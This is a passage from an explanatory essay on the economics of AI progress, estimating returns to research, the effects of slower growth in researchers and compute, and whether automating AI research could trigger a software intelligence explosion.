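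0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.84

a year (after rounding), or 2.3-fold. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, r is ln 3.5 / 0.84, or 1.5. With compute held fixed, only labour's 0.6 counts, which reduces the returns to 0.9.

The ratio is calculated from the logarithms of the growth factors. Dividing the factors themselves happens to give the same result for one year, since 3.5 divided by 2.3 is also about 1.5. But over two years that division gives 2.3, even though nothing about the research has changed. The ratio of logarithms is still 1.5.

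The result of 0.9 is also sensitive to its inputs. It rises to 0.99 if efficiency grows fourfold a year, and falls to 0.72 if losing nine tenths of the compute would slow research threefold. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency might be worth more than one doubling of AI labour. If it were worth two, the result would double, but nobody has measured this conversion well.

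The three calculations agree more closely on what drove past growth in research effort than on returns to labour. Compute accounts for 66% of that growth in the last example, about 70% with the AI Futures Project's figures, and 76% with those of Ho and Whitfill. The calculations are not independent, since all three use similar growth rates and untested weights. Still, compute accounts for most of the growth even in the example that gives labour the larger weight, because the laboratories' chips have multiplied much faster than their staff.

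This changes how to read estimates of r based on staff alone, such as Tadepalli's 1.07. Tadepalli leaves the role of experiment compute to future research. Counting compute as well lowered the estimate to about 0.8. If researchers had to work with a fixed stock of chips, only labour's one-third share of that 0.8 would count, which is less than 0.3.

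## Would slower growth in researchers slow AI progress?

Jones's steady-growth equation implies that slower growth in researchers would eventually slow AI progress, unless extra computing power or AI systems that do research made up for it. In the equation, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort. A laboratory therefore has to keep expanding to make the same percentage gain every year, but it can't multiply its staff every year for long.

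### How long can the laboratories keep multiplying?

If a laboratory with 5,000 employees grew 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI did after ChatGPT's release, it would have about 320,000 employees after five years and about 20 million after ten, more than the population of the Netherlands.

Slower growth postpones the problem. If it grew by 50% a year, the same laboratory would take ten years to reach about 290,000 people. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that a workforce that must double every one to three years will eventually exhaust the supply of talented people. But growing from 5,000 people to 320,000 requires six doublings, which would take six years at the fastest of those rates and 18 at the slowest. The article projects that growth will continue until the end of the decade and slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute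 for researchers by then.

The AI Futures Project also expects hiring to slow. It estimates that human research labour now roughly doubles each year and projects that growth will slow to about 1.5-fold a year by 2030, assuming nobody has built AI with general human-level abilities before then.

These figures are uncertain because estimates differ even for OpenAI's past growth. 80,000 Hours reports about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025, which implies growth of roughly 1.9-fold a year. Other estimates range from 1.6-fold to the 2.3-fold used above.

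Laboratory staff have also grown much faster than the 23% a year that Tadepalli estimates for the sector's research and engineering staff. The laboratories can outgrow the sector only while they employ a rising share of its staff. Once they employ most of the suitable people, they can grow only as fast as universities and other industries supply new ones.

But the sector figure also gives a reason to worry less. If ideas from the whole sector drive progress, 23% annual growth in the sector, or tenfold growth every 11 years, has been enough to sustain progress. The leading laboratories could then stop gaining share without slowing it. A slowdown is a much more urgent concern if laboratory staff are the right measure of research effort.

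### What would the slowdown look like?

Suppose that ideas are getting harder to find, that human labour is the only input, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1). Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for r then implies a β of 0.93. Staff initially grows 2.36-fold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold. The table shows what happens if staff growth then suddenly drops to a lower rate and stays there.

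| Staff growth per year | Efficiency growth per year, after 1 year | After 5 years | Eventually | Total efficiency gain over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.36-fold (no change) | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 100-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 18-fold |
| 1.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 7-fold |
| None | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold | None | 6-fold |

The eventual growth rates of efficiency equal the logarithm of the staff growth factor times r, which is 1.07. Because r is close to 1, efficiency eventually grows at nearly the same rate as staff.

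Progress slows to these rates gradually. When hiring first slows, the laboratory still has all its researchers and the problems are no harder than before, so efficiency keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Over the following months, the problems get harder at almost the old rate, but the staff no longer grows fast enough to compensate.

A complete freeze is the easiest case to calculate. With research effort constant, the growth rate g changes only because rising efficiency makes further gains harder:

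dg/dt = −β · g²

If growth at the time of the freeze is g₀, the solution after t years is

g = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

With g₀ at 0.92 log points a year, β · g₀ is 0.86. Annual growth falls to about 0.5 log points after one year and 0.17 after five. It never reaches zero, because the same researchers keep finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of growth "fizzling out", but efficiency would be six times its starting level after five years.

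The result looks much worse against the old trend, since another five years of 2.5-fold annual growth would have made efficiency 100 times as high. Most of that gap remains even if the laboratory keeps hiring. If its staff grows by 10% a year, which many companies would consider healthy, efficiency rises only sevenfold.

The slowdown is more gradual if researchers often duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, an r of 1.07 implies a β of 0.47, and after a freeze growth falls to 0.64 log points after one year and 0.29 after five. After five years, efficiency would still be growing by about a third a year, compared with a fifth in the table. Growth would eventually slow to the same rates, but it would take longer to reach them.

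Some participants at a conference on Bloom and colleagues' findings proposed a more extreme version of this idea, according to the blog Slate Star Codex. They suggested that only a field's best researchers make progress, and that those people would have joined it anyway. If so, adding half a million merely competent colleagues would achieve nothing, and a hiring freeze would not slow progress. But in that case the growth in staff did not produce the recent progress in AI either, and something else must have kept it steady.

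### Adding computing power

The worked example attributes all the growth in research effort to researchers, but budgets and interviews suggest that most of it comes from experiment compute.

Under Ho and Whitfill's weights and growth rates for OpenAI, efficiency growth would eventually fall from threefold to 2.3-fold a year if the company stopped expanding its staff but kept adding chips at the same rate. It would fall to 1.3-fold a year if the company stopped adding chips but kept hiring.

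This calculation assumes that the laboratory can replace researchers with compute fairly easily (σ = 1). If the two are complements, the laboratory would add compute faster than a fixed staff could use it, and efficiency growth would keep falling.

Slower algorithmic progress would slow overall AI progress by a smaller proportion, because developers can also train models with more computation. 80,000 Hours multiplies fourfold annual growth in training compute by threefold growth in efficiency, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If efficiency stopped improving, effective compute would still grow fourfold a year, or 56% as fast on a logarithmic scale.

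A hiring slowdown alone therefore looks manageable as long as the supply of chips keeps growing at its recent rate. The bigger risk is that hiring and growth in chip supply slow together. Laboratories pay for researchers and chips from the same revenue and investment, so a fall in funding would probably slow both.

### A forecast based on computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in compute would affect AI's abilities. They measured ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half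 of the software tasks that take an expert two hours.

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's total research compute, which includes experiments and training, also grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two trends with a two-part model.

They assume that time horizon (H) depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (C). In growth rates,

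g_H = γ · (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. They also assume that Jones's equation describes algorithmic progress, with experiment compute as the only research input. Efficiency then grows r times as fast as experiment compute. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the same rate, g, the two parts combine into

g_H = γ · (1 + r) · g

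Extra compute makes training runs larger and also helps researchers find better algorithms. Both H and compute have grown at constant rates, so if r is constant, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling that used to take seven months would take 14.

The team looked for separate evidence on γ, because two straight-line trends can't show that one caused the other. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, which holds A roughly fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

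Most of the time horizons in this test were estimated from benchmark scores. Some of the Llama figures came from METR's own tasks, but were measured with less care than usual. The fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. Adjusting for Meta's decision to train small and large Llama models on the same amount of data raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

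The line flattened slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. The evidence also tests only the link between training compute and ability, not the more doubtful assumption that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030, as *The Information* reported them, and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. In these projections, compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028, when growth slows. Under this forecast, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the historical trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

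Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen these delays. When the team let γ decline as models got larger, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

The forecast also leaves out the lag between slower input growth and slower progress. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by noting that compute grows fast enough for efficiency growth to adjust within months. But the adjustment takes longer when inputs grow more slowly. With λ at 1 and inputs growing 1.5-fold a year, efficiency growth takes nearly two years to close half the gap to its new rate. The forecast therefore shows progress slowing somewhat too early.

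### What happens when the model includes people?

In the main forecast, a hiring freeze would have no effect because labour isn't an input. An appendix adds labour, using the simplified equation with σ = 1 and OpenAI staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. In that version, if compute growth halves while staff growth continues, the growth of time horizons falls by about 45%, close to the 50% reduction in the main model.

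The appendix gives labour a weight of about 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill, although their estimate gave that weight to compute. This may be a mix-up, but it doesn't change the conclusion. If compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, as the time horizon has, the reduction is 42% with one set of weights and 47% with the other.

The same formula implies that if staff numbers stopped growing while compute kept growing, the growth of time horizons would fall by only 7% with the larger weight on compute and 16% with the larger weight on labour. If staff numbers had been growing 2.3-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold, it would fall by 12% and 25% respectively.

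These losses are much smaller than those in the first table, where labour was the only input and algorithmic efficiency the only thing that mattered. They are probably closer to what would happen in practice, as long as chips and researchers are reasonably good substitutes. Neither version allows for AI systems taking over research. Whitfill and colleagues say their model assumes no software intelligence explosion and would become inaccurate if one began.

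Newer data also suggest that part of the forecast is too slow. METR (2026) estimated that the 50% time horizon doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models had a 50% time horizon of more than 16 hours by September 2026.

A working month is about 170 hours, so less than three and a half doublings remain. AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2027 if the time horizon doubles every four months, or in autumn 2028 at the older pace of every seven months. In either case, a compute slowdown that begins around 2028 would have little time to cause a delay. The forecast matters more for longer tasks and for higher reliability. At 80% reliability, the time horizon in September 2026 was about three hours.

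### Why might growth slow around 2030?

Chip production may limit AI development before recruitment does. According to 80,000 Hours, the supply of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because AI has taken a larger share of the best factories' capacity. AI now uses about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. If that share doubled, further growth would depend on new factories and their lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

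In a pessimistic case, ASML could supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power for AI would grow by about 50% a year, whereas it has recently grown three- to fivefold a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven years if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically.

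Under the proportional rule from the time-horizon model, if compute growth fell from three- to fivefold a year to 1.5-fold, progress that now takes two years would take between 5.4 and 7.9 years. That is close to the estimate for a slowdown in both inputs, which makes sense because the rule has no separate term for staff that could offset slower compute growth.

Investors may also hesitate before the factories reach their limits. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would rather expand in stages and check the returns each time than increase spending a thousandfold at once. Each stage takes longer than the last. A company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new advanced chip factory takes four to five.

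Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. At its growth rate at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer delays would push that to about 2035. Fewer or smaller experiments in the meantime would make better algorithms harder to find.

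These limits are less fixed than the dates suggest. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size would normally take up to two years. Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months. 80,000 Hours points out that TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, far less than the trillions of dollars AI may soon earn. Money could speed up the construction of factories and power stations, but it is less clear that it could quickly produce many more experienced AI researchers, who need years of training.

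In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lowered its projections for growth in compute and staff, which added about a year to its median forecast for when AI could take over a leading company's coding.

### What does a straight line assume?

People who extrapolate trends can reply that AI research has presumably been getting harder for years, yet progress has stayed on trend. The trend already reflects the rising difficulty, so lowering the forecast to account for it would count it twice.

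Scott Alexander made a broader version of this case in *Is Science Slowing Down?*, a 2018 post on Slate Star Codex. He argued that we should expect exponentially growing inputs to produce steady progress by default, because the alternative is absurd. If economic growth rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the 2% growth of 1930 would be 50% a year by now.

At the conference, someone objected that science must then stagnate, since the number of researchers can't grow exponentially forever. Alexander replied, half in jest, that the "Gods Of Straight Lines" usually defeat common sense. In 1970, a forecaster might have dismissed the idea of a million transistors on one chip within 20 years, or ten billion within 40, but Moore's law continued. Alexander grants that trends sometimes break, citing the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowing of Moore's law.

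Moore's law is a good reason not to dismiss a trend just because its projected values sound ridiculous. But it doesn't show that a trend can continue after its inputs stop growing, because the chip industry kept adding researchers. The chip industry's research effort grew by about 7% a year, a rate an industry can sustain for decades. AI labs have expanded far faster.

The trend in AI progress reflects both the rising difficulty of research and the growth in staff and computing power that offset it. Extending the trend assumes that both will continue. With labour as the only input and r at 1.07, another five years of 2.5-fold annual gains would require about 73 times as many researchers. If growth in computing power provides some of those gains, fewer researchers would be needed, but more chips would have to be supplied.

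The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its earlier forecasting model implicitly treated further percentage gains in software efficiency as no harder than past ones. In that model, if AI tools permanently doubled researchers' productivity, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, instead of only for a while. The project corrected the mistake in its December 2025 update. The correction, together with lower estimates of how much early AI tools help, made its forecast about two years later.

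Another argument for extrapolating the trend is that new sources of progress keep appearing. When the gains from training ever larger models seemed to be running out in 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and progress sped up. 80,000 Hours argues that such shifts happen because researchers look for a new approach once they see diminishing returns from the old one. It counts a new driver of progress every year or two and a more fundamental advance, such as the Transformer, about once a decade.

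This is a good reason to doubt predictions of a slowdown based on one method nearing its limit. But the article's argument depends on computing power and research talent continuing to grow. Research effort produces new methods, so the past rate of discovery already reflects rapid growth in the number of researchers. In the example with labour as the only input, new methods would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by about 2.36 every year to replace that growth. A single breakthrough, however large, would provide a one-time gain without sustaining the rate of progress.

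Reinforcement learning also grew in a way that can't be repeated. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. 80,000 Hours reports that it now uses the majority and can grow only as fast as training compute overall. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. As of October 2026, 80,000 Hours still estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months.

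Continued fast progress would not yet refute the slowdown argument, because computing power is still growing quickly and the effects of slower hiring take years to appear. The argument also allows for the possibility, which Alexander suggested in 2018, that AI systems could do the research, so the number of people available would no longer limit progress. AI researchers in a survey expected AI to start doing science in about thirty years and to outperform human researchers soon afterwards.

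## Could AI systems replace the missing researchers?

AI systems could replace the researchers that laboratories can't hire, as long as the systems can do the work and the laboratories have enough chips to run them. Better algorithms would then both improve the next model and reduce the computation each automated researcher needs, so laboratories could run more of them on the same chips.

Such feedback is common and usually undramatic. Chan and colleagues give the example of better computer chips, which run better chip-design tools. Its effect depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder.

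### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research and work as well as people. Research effort is then proportional to the number of systems the chips can run, which is algorithmic efficiency (A) times the amount of hardware (C). With λ at 1, Jones's growth equation becomes

g_A = δ · (A · C) · A^(−β) = δ · C · A^(1−β)

When λ is 1, β equals 1/r, so with fixed hardware the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−1/r). Each gain in efficiency speeds up the next if r is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and slows it if r is below 1.

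The table uses values of r from the estimates discussed earlier and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes one month.

| r | Change in growth rate per doubling of efficiency | Months until efficiency has doubled ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −16% | 25 |
| 1 | none | 10 |
| 1.07 | +5% | 8.2 |
| 1.89 | +39% | 3.5 |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. AI reaches that level less than two months sooner if r is 1.07 than if r is exactly 1, so crossing the threshold makes little difference at first.

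The value of r makes a large difference later. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. In this equation, any r above 1 produces both. Efficiency would become infinite after about 23 months at an r of 1.07 and after less than four months at 1.89. Since efficiency can't become infinite, r must eventually fall.

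If researchers duplicate each other's work, the growth rate varies as A^(λ(1−1/r)). With λ at 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 18% when r is 1.89, compared with 39% without duplication. When r is 0.8, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 8%, compared with 16% without duplication. Duplication makes both the acceleration and the slowdown gentler, but doesn't determine which happens. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion.

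### Faster progress without an explosion

Most of the debate is about whether r is above 1 when hardware is fixed. But AI could make up for a shortage of researchers even if r is below 1, because laboratories keep buying chips.

If hardware grows at a steady rate, g_C, the AI workforce grows at g_A + g_C. In steady growth, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort:

g_A = r · (g_A + g_C)

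Solving for g_A gives

g_A = r · g_C / (1 − r)

In the pessimistic case that 80,000 Hours describes for the years after 2029, hardware grows 1.5-fold a year. If r is 0.5, efficiency also grows 1.5-fold a year, and the AI workforce grows 2.25-fold. That is almost as fast as the leading laboratories have been hiring, and it could continue as long as the supply of chips kept growing. With the same hardware growth and an r of 0.8, efficiency would grow about fivefold a year.

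These figures are too optimistic if research also needs chips for experiments. Suppose experiment compute has a weight of two thirds in research effort and AI labour one third, with σ at 1. Better algorithms then increase only the labour input, so research effort grows at g_C + g_A/3. With r at 0.8 and the same growth in hardware, efficiency grows 1.56-fold a year, compared with 1.24-fold for a fixed human staff with the same chips. AI researchers therefore roughly double the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency without causing an explosion.

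If r is below 1, steady hardware growth can't turn a slowdown into an explosion, because the formula gives a constant growth rate. Hardware growth would have to accelerate too. AI could accelerate it by designing better chips, or by earning the money to build more factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

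*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Loops that depend on new chip factories start more slowly.

### Would better software be enough?

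Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine the case with fixed hardware in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start at the point where AI can do every task in AI research. A company can then use the chips that trained its best model to run copies of it. They estimate that in 2025 those chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expect the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

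Ten million copies of the first such systems might do the work of only a few thousand people, because each copy might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson expect this thinking time to fall quickly. They roughly guess that software efficiency, which they thought was doubling every six months, would start to double every month or two.

They illustrate what happens next with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the chips can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the second doubling, and four researchers need 4.5 months for the third, so progress slows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number keeps rising by half each time. Two researchers finish the second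 doubling in 1.5 months, and every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

Eth and Davidson based their estimate of r on studies of past progress, including the value of about 1.4 for computer vision. They raised the estimate to a range of roughly 1 to 4 because those studies leave out post-training and new capabilities, each of which might double r. They then halved both ends of the range, to 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened.

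Halving the range is a judgement, and the reduction may be too small. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill's budget shares imply, a range of 1 to 4 becomes roughly 0.3 to 1.3.

But progress could be very fast at first even if it later slows down. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think that may be similar to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined.

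### Limits on how far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated a scenario in which a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but their median assumption is that software progress speeds up only eightfold, because the systems duplicate work and share a fixed stock of chips for experiments.

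After this initial boost, each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

Here p is λ multiplied by labour's share of research effort. A low p means that progress speeds up or slows down gradually. The simulation drew from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
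| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limit | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |

Davidson and Houlden reached their median for r through a series of adjustments. They also started with 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because better training methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to account for post-training. They lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new, larger scales of hardware to explore. They then subtracted 0.5 for the easy improvements that people and earlier AI systems would already have found. The result, 1.2, is close to the starting value, but several of the adjustments are large and have little evidence behind them.

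Software can't keep improving forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, until it reaches zero at a limit. With their median values, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, when software has improved about 70-fold. Progress then begins to slow, although it is still much faster than before automation. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for 72% of the way.

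To estimate the limit, they compared AI training with human learning. They estimated that 30 years of human learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumed that training the first AI that can automate research would take 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement. They then allowed for further improvement by a factor of 10^4 to 10^10, partly because the Chinchilla formula for dividing a training budget implies that the brain has far too many connections for the amount it experiences.

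James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this last step in the podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Taken literally, the formula implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. If the true limit is much closer, r would fall below 1 sooner. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the whole approach. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that predictions of rapid self-improvement depend on growth assumptions with too little support.

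In 57% of the simulations, AI made at least as much progress in one year as it would in three years at recent rates. In 18%, it made at least ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress, so getting three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. An initial speed-up of more than sixfold would achieve that in a year even if progress never accelerated further. About 60% of the initial speed-ups in their range are above sixfold, so the 57% result depends much more on the initial speed-up than on further acceleration.

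### When people still do some of the work

Both studies assume that AI can do all the research. In practice, AI is likely to take over some tasks before others. If AI can write code almost instantly but people still have to choose the experiments, research can go only as fast as people can choose them.

Economists call this the Baumol effect. Tadepalli traces the argument to a 2019 model of economic growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They emphasised that explosive growth requires full automation, because fast progress on some tasks can't sustain it while other essential tasks lag behind. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also examine how "weak links" restrain explosive growth in a 2026 paper.

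Tadepalli applies the model to AI research. Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do, and let σ now measure how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Even with unlimited AI labour and the same number of people, research output can rise by a factor of at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks only people can do | Maximum gain if σ = 0 | Maximum gain if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
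| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 130,000-fold |

With σ at 0, the slowest task limits output. Once AI does half the tasks, the researchers can all move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people and output doubles. With a higher σ, doing much more of the automated work partly makes up for slow progress on the rest. Nobody has estimated this σ for AI research, so Tadepalli took the value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of automation.

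The limit rises quickly as people's share of the tasks shrinks. If that share shrinks fast enough, AI progress in this model can accelerate indefinitely without full automation.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much work AI systems get out of each chip on the tasks they can do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks they can do.

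AI needs to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that people still have to do hold research back. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Suppose it has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000. Its total output can't exceed that of 10,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do, so progress slows just as it would after a hiring freeze.

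An explosion therefore requires both AI labour and the limit set by human tasks to more than double with each doubling of cumulative research effort. In terms of growth rates, the two conditions are

r_E = g_E / g_S > 1

r_C = g_H / ((1 − σ) · g_S) > 1

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_S is the growth rate of research effort, and g_H is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. The factor 1/(1 − σ) comes from the formula for the maximum gain. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

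The first ratio is the 1.07 that Tadepalli calculated from efficiency gains and laboratory staff. The second is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli inferred the shrinking human share from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. The next step is to find out how much of the work consists of long tasks.

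For this, Tadepalli used 96 tasks from METR's collection that skilled people had completed under timed conditions. Among the longer ones, the share of working hours in tasks above a given length falls as that length to the power −1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that only people can still do. Since 2023 the time horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that to software, the part that would continue with fixed hardware. This gives

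r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

This looks well above 1, but the exponent of 1.31 was estimated from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. AI research includes projects that last months, and these tasks provide very little evidence about them. When Tadepalli fitted the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent fell to 0.52, which would reduce r_C to about 1.4.

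Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations, so it is more likely to prevent an explosion. This conclusion is more reliable than the 49% figure because it depends only on which return is lower. Both returns are ratios with the growth of research effort in the denominator, so an error in that growth figure would affect them equally.

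The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions held, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges of inputs to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would change the result a great deal. For example, the central estimate is that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. If it were twofold, with the same spread, efficiency would improve fast enough in about 30% of simulations instead of 56%, so both conditions could hold in at most about 30%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

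Even perfect data on these inputs wouldn't show whether an explosion will happen, because the model leaves out important parts of AI research. It doesn't account for experiment compute, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. It also omits full automation and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli presents the results as evidence that an explosion is plausible, and as a reason to measure efficiency more carefully.

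### Gains that came from bigger training runs

The measured gains from scale-dependent improvements partly reflect larger training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep scaling up its training runs, so estimates of r that include these gains are too high for a period of fixed hardware.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports figures from Gundlach and colleagues that show how large the effect could be. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient counting the growth in training runs, but only 155 times as efficient with training runs held at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months on the first measure and every 13 months on the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single invention, the Transformer.

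In September 2026, Davidson wrote that holding training compute constant might halve both the rate of algorithmic progress and r, which could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. By late November, Davidson had come to think the effect was small, because AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

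In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests its 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain is 2.5-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, this correction reduces the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.07 would fall to about 0.8. The best estimates of r are so close to 1 that even a small correction could determine whether progress accelerates.

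Davidson's reply also applies only to the companies' unpublished internal measurements. Many public estimates compare algorithms across several years, so they need a larger correction. Some forecasts already include one; Davidson and Houlden, for example, reduce r from 3 to 1.7.

The same evidence could also mean an explosion is more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithms useful, a company that automated its research after another large increase in computing power might find many improvements that are out of reach today. Forethought therefore considers the overall effect uncertain.

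### Running short of data

Better data has probably produced much of the measured progress in algorithms, and people wrote most of that data. Relying on human-written data could become a problem once AI systems are better at research than the people they learned from. Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

Companies now train AI by paying experts to demonstrate difficult work and by turning complex software into exercises. Both methods rely on skills people already have. To surpass the best people, AI would have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. Davidson thinks this is possible but harder.

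Today's models are good at working with the Transformer partly because people have written so much about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, its successors would have no textbooks, tutorials or code to learn from. They might be worse at research with the new method than with the old one until AI had generated enough examples.

Davidson answers that these difficulties would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step takes 50% longer but is still shorter than the last, progress still accelerates. In Jones's equation, this means a lower δ with the same r. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

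The argument depends on the extra cost staying constant. If each improvement in data quality beyond the human level were harder than the last, data would raise β and lower r. Whether this would happen is unknown, because there is no record of progress beyond that level. Davidson also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because few examples exist of skills such as choosing a good research question.

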